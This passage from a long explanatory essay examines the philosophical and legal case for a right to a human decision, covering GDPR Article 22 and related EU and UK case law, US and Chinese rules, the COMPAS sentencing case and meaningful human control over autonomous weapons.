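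Volokh would say that a judge's sense of responsibility is useful only because it helps produce fair results. Tasioulas thinks it also has value in itself and points out that people who lose in court may still be glad that a judge took responsibility for the decision. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would prefer an algorithm, reports that the offenders she has worked with want a human judge even if one might make more mistakes.

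That report shows that some people want a judge who answers to them, but not that they have a right to one. According to the abstract of an earlier version of Tasioulas's chapter, such considerations do not by themselves prove that AI could never properly replace human judges. They show what might be lost, but not how much accuracy, speed or money would be worth giving up to keep it.

### Democracy and answering to one another

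Citizens in a democracy make laws together and have to live under them. When an official applies those laws to a citizen who has planned her life around them, each treats the other as someone who can act for reasons. Tasioulas calls this *reciprocity* and sees juries as a way to extend it, because they let ordinary citizens judge one another. An AI system may apply the law correctly, but it is not a fellow citizen bound by that law.

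Susienka's version, based on the philosopher John Dewey, concerns the effect on citizens over time. Dewey thought that democracy breaks down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who imposes a harsh sentence in person is likely to wonder whether the law is too harsh, but software could impose the same sentence ten thousand times without anyone having to consider that question. Such doubts don't always lead to change. Robodebt continued despite repeated tribunal rulings against it.

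Huq shares some of these concerns. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing power, so it may strengthen governments and big companies that already have power over ordinary people. But Huq doubts that individuals could reverse this by asking for human decisions one at a time. Decades of experience with the rights of criminal defendants suggest that the state often finds other ways to exert pressure. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power directly. A political system can also keep its laws open to revision in other ways, such as through its legislature.

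This is a good objection to an individual right but a weaker one to a public rule. If citizens have a shared interest in judging one another, a single defendant cannot waive it by choosing an AI judge. The democratic argument therefore supports a ban on machines in certain roles better than it supports a right to opt out. It is also consistent with the suggestion, in the abstract listed by OxTalks, that broader principles of justice may often serve the aims of the right's supporters better than an individual right could.

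### What the critics propose instead

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect fair procedure, privacy and equality. In the Psyche essay, Huq prefers to enforce this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a partial picture of how a system performs.

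Huq would not use machines for everything. They are unsuitable where there is too little past data or nothing reliable to measure, as critics say of software that rates teachers. Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical element, at least for now. (Susienka lists Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but this exclusion is a limit on what machines can do well, not a right.)

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Huq and argues for a right to a *better* decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Governments should compare the two on the qualities that matter, and test and audit any system they use. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. One piece of evidence is that people who use eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more likely to return to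 the site than customers who never had a dispute. But unlike defendants or benefits claimants, eBay's customers chose to trade there and can leave.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most strongly on a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transportation. Susienka's argument offers an explanation. Higher stakes make errors worse, which favors the more accurate decision-maker, human or machine, but they also make it more important that someone takes responsibility for the decision.

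In a more recent critique, *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl considers the purposes people have given for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl instead wants the law to support human agency before, after and above the loop. In the benefits agency, that might mean letting claimants help set the rules, giving them a good way to appeal and making someone answerable for the decision to use the software.

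Defenders can accept most of these proposals and still object that how an official reaches a decision can matter, as well as whether it is correct. Tasioulas compares this to choosing a life partner. A parent or a data analyst might choose better for you, but you still have a reason to choose for yourself. An audit may also do nothing for a claimant whose payment has already stopped. Huq answers that resources are limited and that improving the system will often help more people. This is plausible for a system that makes many small decisions, but less so when one decision can take away twenty years of someone's life.

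### A prison sentence and a parking fine

Suppose a court has to sentence a woman for a serious assault, and a city has to decide whether to fine a driver $40 because a camera recorded the driver's car in a one-hour space for 90 minutes.

| Ground | The prison sentence | The parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Strong, because the decision will reshape her life | Very weak, because little is at stake |
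| Reasons | Strong, because the judge must weigh moral reasons and explain the result | Partly survives, because she needs the rule, the evidence and a way to object |
| Responsibility | Strong, because someone should answer for this particular sentence | Weak, because the city can answer for the whole scheme and refund mistakes |
| Democracy | Strong, because the court punishes her in the public's name | Weak, provided the public can change the rule |

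The grounds together support barring machines from making the final decision on a prison sentence. A right to contest the sentence would be a poor substitute, because a defendant who did not appeal would go to prison without any person having judged that she should. Huq might reach a similar result by arguing that software could predict whether a defendant will offend again, but deciding how much punishment she deserves is an ethical judgement.

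Human decisions can also be seriously inconsistent. Tasioulas cites a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Huq reports that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. A ban on machine sentencing would therefore be much easier to defend if courts also tried to reduce inconsistency, for example by using software to flag unusual sentences after judges propose them.

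The parking fine needs much less. The camera's evidence is like the friend's glance at the laptop, because it depends on where the car actually was. If the rule simply sets a one-hour limit, Huq would say that further reasons make no difference, as with a numerical speed limit. The driver still needs a way to show that the camera misread her license plate, but a second program might be able to check that. But if the city excuses drivers in unforeseen emergencies, someone has to judge whether hers was one. In that case, reasons give modest support to a right to contest the fine before a person, though none of the grounds requires a person to approve every fine.

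The stakes can change later. If the driver does not pay and the city wants to seize the car she needs for work, that is a new decision with much more serious consequences. The case for a human decision should depend on those consequences, not on the original $40.

### What greater accuracy would change

Some people want a human decision only because they expect the machine to make more mistakes than a person would, and that reason disappears if the machine makes fewer. Greater accuracy also weakens the need to give reasons so that errors can be corrected. It eases the worry about a responsibility gap too, because fewer people suffer a wrong for which nobody is to blame. Both concerns remain to some degree, since even a very accurate system will get some cases wrong.

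Making an AI system more accurate does not explain its decisions. Tasioulas cites the legal scholar Emily Berman's observation that more complex and powerful algorithms tend to be more opaque, so a more accurate system's decisions might be harder to explain. Better ways of explaining AI decisions would help, but they would have to be developed separately.

The arguments from recognition respect, answerability and democratic reciprocity do not weaken, because each already assumes that the machine's answer is correct. Huq's reason for excluding machines from ethical decisions is more vulnerable because it depends on what machine learning can do, and Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that mostly made predictions from past data. Coglianese notes that by March 2023 a version of ChatGPT had passed the US bar exam in the 90th percentile. Passing an exam is not the same as judging well, but a limit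 based on ability can change as machines improve.

Insisting on a human decision also does more harm as software becomes more accurate. Suppose that judges would get 500 out of 10,000 prison sentences seriously wrong, and software only 100. Keeping the judges would mean 400 more unjust sentences. Recognition respect would be as valuable as before, but it is hard to believe that the people who received those sentences would think it worth the injustice. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that a defendant might reasonably prefer it if courts in her country have a history of biased treatment. Unlike a ban on machine decisions, a right to opt out of them would let her accept the software's judgement.

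## How to apply the law on decisions made by machine alone

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a right to a human decision, but European law has included a limited version of this right for decades. The current version is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect the individual concerned. Organizations may still automate such decisions if they meet certain conditions. Most comparable laws elsewhere also allow full automation under certain conditions.

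Applying Article 22 means asking five questions in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them about as seriously?
4. Does one of three exceptions apply?
5. Are the required safeguards in place?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", Article 22 does not apply to the decision. If all three answers are "yes" but the answer to either of the last two questions is "no", the decision is unlawful.

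### What the drafters feared

The rule began in France's data protection law of January 6, 1978. Under that law, a court could not base any judgement of a person's behavior on an automated profile of their personality, but public authorities and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

The EU adopted a version of the second rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. When the European Commission first proposed the directive in 1990, it feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", the trail of records about them, and that people would lose any influence over the result. In its revised proposal of 1992, the Commission also worried that officials might give a computer's answer too much weight because it looks objective, and stop taking responsibility.

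Article 22 deals better with decisions made by machine alone than with officials who trust the computer too much. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not cover cases where the official really does decide.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, extended the rule in the 1995 directive. The directive covered only processing that evaluated someone's personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or conduct, while Article 22 of the GDPR also covers automated decisions made without such profiling. The GDPR added an explicit right to human intervention and stricter conditions for sensitive data, but it also gave organizations a new exception for decisions based on the person's explicit consent.

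### Is there a decision?

An organization can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only supplies information and that someone else decides. The Court of Justice of the EU limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

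The court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

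The ruling does not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the law to apply. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is not conclusive, because a lender might check each application independently and usually reach the same result. A better test is what happens to applicants who have a low score but good evidence that they can repay. If the lender refuses nearly all of them, the score is determining the outcome.

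It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organization. When the benefits agency's own software proposes a suspension and its official approves it, the agency both makes the decision and holds the information needed to explain it. The gap that worried the judges does not arise, so the second question matters more.

### Did a machine decide alone?

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if someone with the authority and competence to change it has considered the relevant data. An organization cannot avoid the rule by having an employee routinely apply whatever the machine produces.

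This test depends on whether a person contributed to the decision, which is separate from whether that person is a gate or a switch. An official who approves every suspension by reflex is still a gate, but the law may treat the decision as solely automated. An employee on the loop who could have halted a suspension but never opened the file has not contributed to the decision either.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about how the test applied to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's employees had investigated the cases, so Article 22 did not apply. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about several of the drivers, because it found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic and that Uber had not shown what its employees knew or what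 they were qualified to judge.

The disagreement was largely about evidence, most of which the company held. An organization that relies on human involvement should therefore be able to show what reviewers saw, how long they spent on a case and how often they changed the result, since a job description that calls them "reviewers" is not enough.

### Are the effects serious enough?

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for instance by cancelling a benefit. Even a small parking fine does this, because the driver owes money. The moral arguments for having a human decide, unlike this legal test, are much weaker when little is at stake.

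Other decisions count if their effects are similarly significant. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text that guides its interpretation, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The sum involved need not be large. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, arose from a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also treated Uber's automated allocation of rides as significant for drivers because their income depends on it. An email filter that misplaces a newsletter would not normally qualify.

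### Does an exception apply?

Under the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" on solely automated decisions. It applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though its wording, a right "not to be subject to" such a decision, might suggest that people have to object first. An organization therefore needs an exception before it automates the decision.

**Contract.** The decision may be necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. Most disputes concern the word "necessary". On a strict reading, a bank does not need to automate a decision that an employee could make. The bank can reply that it could not offer small loans as cheaply or quickly if employees had to read every application.

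**EU or national law** may authorize the decision if it also protects the person's rights. Recital 71 mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion, and this exception is the natural one for a benefits agency. But the Court of Justice of the EU held that national laws must comply with the GDPR's other principles and cannot fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against an individual's. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on the use of credit scores was a sufficient basis for creating them.

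The person's explicit consent can be a basis for the decision, but it is a weak one when she has no real choice, such as when she needs the income.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. The organization then needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Awkwardly, software that decides a claimant's payment has to meet these conditions if it reads her hospital letter, but may not have to if it ignores the letter. Under Recital 71, solely automated decisions should not concern children at all.

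### Are the safeguards in place?

For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the court held that national laws authorizing automated decisions must guarantee the same three rights.

Under all three exceptions, a person must be able to step in after the machine has decided. A benefits agency may let software make the first decision, but the agency would break the law if nobody could review or change the result. Article 22 therefore permits a good deal of automation but rules out fully autonomous systems, in the strict sense, for the decisions it covers.

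#### The right to an explanation

People can seldom contest a decision they do not understand. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a woman known as CK could not get a €10 phone contract because the company's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied even suggested that she was creditworthy.

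In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained itself properly. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had given her nothing more. She went back to court, and a court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores from the same calculation.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show the material to the authority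 or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This right is useful but limited. Suppose the company tells CK that she would have passed with an address in another district. She would then know what to contest, but not whether the address is a good predictor of unpaid bills. Enforcing the right can also take longer than most people would tolerate for a phone contract. CK's case took more than five years from the 2019 ruling to the answer from Luxembourg.

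### A refused loan, test by test

Suppose a woman in an EU country applies online to borrow €5,000. A credit agency scores her at 540, the bank's software rejects everyone below 600, and the refusal arrives within seconds.

| Question | The bank's refusal | The agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes | Yes, because the bank's rule makes the score decisive |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes, because no employee saw the application | Yes, if software alone calculated it |
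| Are the effects serious enough? | Yes, and recital 71 uses this example | Yes, because the score costs her the loan |
| Does an exception apply? | Possibly the contract exception, if automation is necessary | Doubtful without her consent or a suitable national law |
| Are the safeguards in place? | Only if an employee can hear her and reverse the refusal | Only if the agency also lets her contest the score before a person |

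The answer to the fourth question is uncertain for the agency because she has no contract with it. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organization that decides how to use personal data, so the agency might argue that her proposed contract with the bank is enough. It would still have to show that automated scoring was necessary for that contract.

Suppose the bank sends every application below 600 to an employee, who reviews 200 a day and has never approved one. The bank can say a person decided, but the Uber appeal suggests that a court would ask what that person contributed. If the employee instead asks applicants for payslips and approves those with sufficient income, a refusal is no longer solely automated. The score may also stop being a decision in its own right, because the bank no longer draws on it so strongly.

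If the bank has broken the rules, she can complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. The authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of this entitles her to the loan, because a careful employee may review her application and refuse it again for a good reason.

### Britain permits first and protects afterwards

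The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect on February 5, 2026.

An organization in the EU needs an exception before it may let a machine make a significant decision alone, while one in Britain generally does not. British organizations still need a lawful ground for using the data, and they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

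Two restrictions on these decisions remain. If a decision uses sensitive data, the organization needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. Organizations also may not make these decisions by machine alone if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground that does not require them to weigh their purposes against the individual's interests.

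For the woman who wants to borrow €5,000, the main difference is on the fourth question, because a British bank would not have to show that automation was necessary for the contract. It could lawfully automate the first decision if it gave her notice, heard her objections and had someone reconsider the refusal. The EU rule gives her more protection before the decision, while the protections afterwards are similar on paper. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

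Police forces and other criminal justice bodies have their own version of this rule in the Data Protection Act, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). In that version, a legal effect counts only if it is adverse.

#### What counts as meaningful

The British rules define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The British definition is clearer than the EU text, which does not define "solely".

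But Article 22D lets a minister change what the definition covers by making regulations that declare a particular kind of involvement meaningful or not meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. The regulations could stop employers from passing off a token check as a human decision, or they could declare a fairly limited check sufficient.

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local authorities, points out that human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a safeguard the law requires organizations to provide. The special rules for solely automated decisions do not apply if a council officer properly considers a case before the decision. If the officer becomes involved only after a complaint, the rules do apply, and the officer's review is one of the safeguards.

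Many organizations appear to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's conclusion that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, and reports that they did not realize it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but an employer that does not recognize an automated decision is unlikely to offer a rejected applicant a human review. The ICO updated its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on March 31 to explain how to recognize such decisions.

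#### Parliament's criticism

In its announcement of September 14, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called on the government to make these rules clearer so that the safeguards work in practice, and to strengthen protection against the misuse of automated decisions. It also said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement.

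The British definition already implies that last point, since a person who contributes nothing is not meaningfully involved. The committee's more important complaint is that people often cannot use their rights because they do not know that a machine was involved or have no effective way to challenge the result. It recommends that organizations disclose their use of AI systems with significant effects. They would also have to explain fully and clearly what the system is for, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). A woman who knows that software rejected her job application can at least ask for a person to review it.

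The 2025 Act removed the general prohibition on decisions made by machine alone, which had protected people even if they never complained. It kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, overstated the change when she told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's outlook on AI had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, as Computer Weekly reports.

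The government was due to reply on November 14, 2026, but had not published a reply by December 1. That day, ten campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister to complain about the delay (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). They want a human rights-based AI law and an independent regulator.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle the argument about contracts in favor of companies, because a machine's decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

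For the €5,000 loan, the proposal would remove the strongest objection to the bank's use of the contract exception, but the bank would still have to provide the safeguards. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). As in Britain, such a change could matter most to people who never complain.

National governments seemed reluctant at first to change Article 22. An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, appeared to have removed the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on their formal position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council will now negotiate the final law. Members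 of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection proposals, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS in its *Data Privacy Ranking*.

As of December 2026, the change is still only a proposal, so the existing Article 22 applies. The early compromise text does not rule out the change, because negotiators can restore or alter it until they agree on a final version.

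### Similar rules elsewhere

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, opened for signature in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having their views taken into consideration". A law can authorize an exception if it includes suitable safeguards. People can also ask for the reasoning behind processing when its results are applied to them.

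China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse to let an organization make such a decision solely by automated means. Unlike the EU's prohibition, this right protects only people who use it. The same article requires automated decisions to be fair and forbids unreasonable differences in the prices offered to individuals.

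The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws vary. Colorado's privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling used in important decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. Its regulations distinguish three levels of human participation. A company must honor the opt-out if the processing is solely automated or if a person reviews it only superficially, but it may refuse if a person has meaningfully considered the data and can change the result. California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 1, 2027.

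All these laws accept automation on certain terms. Where the terms depend on human involvement, an organization can avoid some duties by adding a person, so regulators have had to define what that person must do. (The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty of human oversight on high-risk systems.)

### Constitutional limits and the right to liberty

Data protection statutes can change, as Britain's did. Constitutions are harder to amend, and France's Constitutional Council has relied on the French one to limit the use of machines that change their own rules.

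In 2018 the French parliament wanted to let public authorities base more decisions about individuals on algorithms alone. The Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, allowed this on June 12, subject to conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. People must be able to appeal, and the authority cannot decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

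The authority must also understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a way they can understand, how it worked in their case. The council concluded that such a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This requires a person to approve changes to the rules, even though nobody reviews each decision. A benefits agency could use software that learned from past cases, as long as officials approved each new version before it affected claimants. The duty to explain may be harder to meet, because a large neural network can be impossible to explain in detail even if nobody has changed it for years.

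#### Risk scores and prison

Liberty has a narrower meaning in law than in philosophy. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and imprisonment is the clearest loss of liberty. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing.

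Police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly used his sex as a factor.

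The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that the defendant could check the answers and public records that had gone into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a judge may not use a score to determine whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing a score must also warn judges about the score's secrecy, its reliance on group data and doubts about its accuracy for minority offenders.

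These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who has seen "high risk" cannot easily forget it, and a general warning does not specify how far to discount the score. Loomis's case also shows why a rule about *solely* automated decisions would do little to help defendants, because a human judge sentenced him and he objected to the information the judge used.

In the EU, a directive on law enforcement covers criminal sentencing, and the GDPR does not. The directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorizes them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects people from arbitrary detention. It lists the grounds on which a state may detain someone and entitles every detainee to a prompt court ruling on whether the detention is lawful. Article 6 adds the right to a fair trial before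 an independent and impartial tribunal. The Convention dates from 1950 and does not mention automated judges, but a government that wanted to use one would have to show that doing so met these requirements.

The right to liberty in Article 5 would not help the benefits claimant, because losing an income is not detention. She would have to rely on other rights, such as data protection, a fair hearing or the protection of property, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied to welfare payments. In law, she would generally need to show that someone had breached one of these rights, whereas a republican philosopher might say that the agency's unchecked power makes her unfree even if it never stops her payment. Someone who feels that an app is gradually steering her life may have no claim under Article 22 if the app never makes a significant enough decision about her.

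## How to judge weapons that select targets without a human decision

European law lets machines make serious decisions about people partly because a person can change the result afterwards. A benefits agency can restore a payment and compensate the claimant, but someone killed by a weapon cannot appeal and nobody can undo the mistake, so the use of force is the hardest case for full autonomy.

The right to life does not forbid all killing in war. Under international humanitarian law (the law of war), soldiers may kill enemy fighters, but they may not attack civilians (the principle of distinction) or launch attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage (proportionality). A critic of autonomous weapons therefore has to show either that these weapons would kill people the law protects, or that a machine should not kill even those a soldier may lawfully shoot.

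### The loop applied to weapons

Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Its report *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the role left to people:

- An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command.
- An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it.
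- An out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires with no human input.

*Losing Humanity* counted the last group as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. By that standard, a weapon that gave its operator half a second to veto a shot would count as fully autonomous.

A weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention and still not be fully autonomous in the strict sense. For example, a commander might still be able to recall a drone that selects its own targets, or study its results and change its software. "Autonomous weapon" is therefore a clearer name for this kind of weapon than "fully autonomous weapon".

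People disagree about whether such weapons already exist, partly because international law has no agreed definition. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a wide scale. A missile that picks one ship out of a convoy after launch also fits the usual definition, but few people would call it a killer robot.

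### Meaningful human control

A person in the loop may not know what the weapon is about to hit. Campaigners and many governments have therefore demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they often don't agree on what it means. Some authors insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Another thinks careful planning under NATO's existing procedures is enough.

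*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition of meaningful human control on the philosophy of moral responsibility. According to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose fear of open spaces keeps him from going out to help a stranger is not responding to a reason he accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else implanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, so they apply similar conditions to it.

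They call one condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose commanders would hold fire if children were present. Tracking then requires three things:

1. If children were at the target, the system would detect them.
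2. If no children were there, it would not report any.
3. If it detected children, the attack would stop.

A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Like the program that recognized wolves by the snow around them, a weapon might rely on the wrong cue. If everyone near a certain base was a soldier, it could correctly identify soldiers by their location for months, then fire on a family walking past. No system is perfectly reliable, so someone also has to decide how reliable a weapon must be.

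The reasons can be those of the operator, designers, commanders or lawmakers, so people may disagree about whether a weapon is under control because they disagree about whose reasons count. Control does not make a weapon's use right, since an army can use a weapon it fully controls for a massacre.

The other condition is *tracing*. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to AI, quotes this condition as requiring that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with the system. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. They need not be operating the system when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, operators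 have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

#### Control without approval, and approval without control

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. Suppose a warship's captain checks that no civilian aircraft are near, then switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The gun is still plausibly under meaningful human control, because it reliably does what the captain has good reason to want, and the captain knows its limits and turns it off when an airliner approaches.

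Suppose an officer has to approve every strike on a list of buildings that a computer has labeled "military". One building has since become a hospital, but nothing on the screen shows this. The officer would never knowingly bomb a hospital, but that reason for refusing cannot affect the attack, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails if nobody involved was in a position to understand how the system could go wrong. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that putting an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a requirement because operators have limited information and little time, and the way a system presents its results can bias them.

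*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) defines "meaningful human control" more narrowly, requiring that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack. The ship's gun would meet that standard only if the crew could stop it in time, while the officer with the list would meet it easily. Readers told that a weapon is under meaningful human control therefore need to know which definition the writer is using.

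### Objections to killing by machine

The argument that someone should bear the moral weight of a grave decision is strongest when the decision is to kill. Christof Heyns, who called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons as a UN investigator in 2013, added that a machine reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with "no avenue, futile or not," of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

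An artillery shell offers no such avenue either. A defender of Heyns can answer that a person at least chose where to aim the shell. But people also program an autonomous weapon and choose where to launch it, and Shany and Shereshevsky concede that it is unclear how those decisions differ morally from a soldier's. The answer depends on whether deciding to attack "any tank in this valley" counts as a decision about the crew of each tank. That is easier to accept if the commander knows roughly what is in the valley than if the weapon will search a city for a week.

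The accountability objection is more practical. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of what they knew and intended. If a weapon unexpectedly attacks a wedding, the commander may not have foreseen it, and the programmer may not have known where the weapon would be used. Human Rights Watch argued that such obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter future crimes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blaming someone who lacked real control would be unfair and that the charge might fail in court.

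As with civilian systems, this responsibility gap is only partial. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it cannot recognize civilians deserves blame, and the state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Some scholars also want a new system of liability for such cases, but it would compensate the families without punishing anyone.

### The case that machines would obey the law better

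Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that human soldiers often break the law. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and a machine has none of these motives. Several legal scholars argue that autonomous weapons might eventually follow the law of war at least as well as people do. Some also argue that, under certain conditions, the law could require an army to use them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to arguments that count soldiers' compassion but ignore their deliberate killing of civilians.

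If these scholars are right, banning the weapons would lead to more civilian deaths. Whether they are right is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the task. Recognizing a tank in a desert is far easier than judging whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

Shany and Shereshevsky take no side on that question. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than soldiers, and they still object. Their argument runs as follows:

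1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
2. A soldier can therefore spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill.
3. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target cannot do this.
4. Using it takes away a choice that is part of the dignity of the soldier and of the person under attack.

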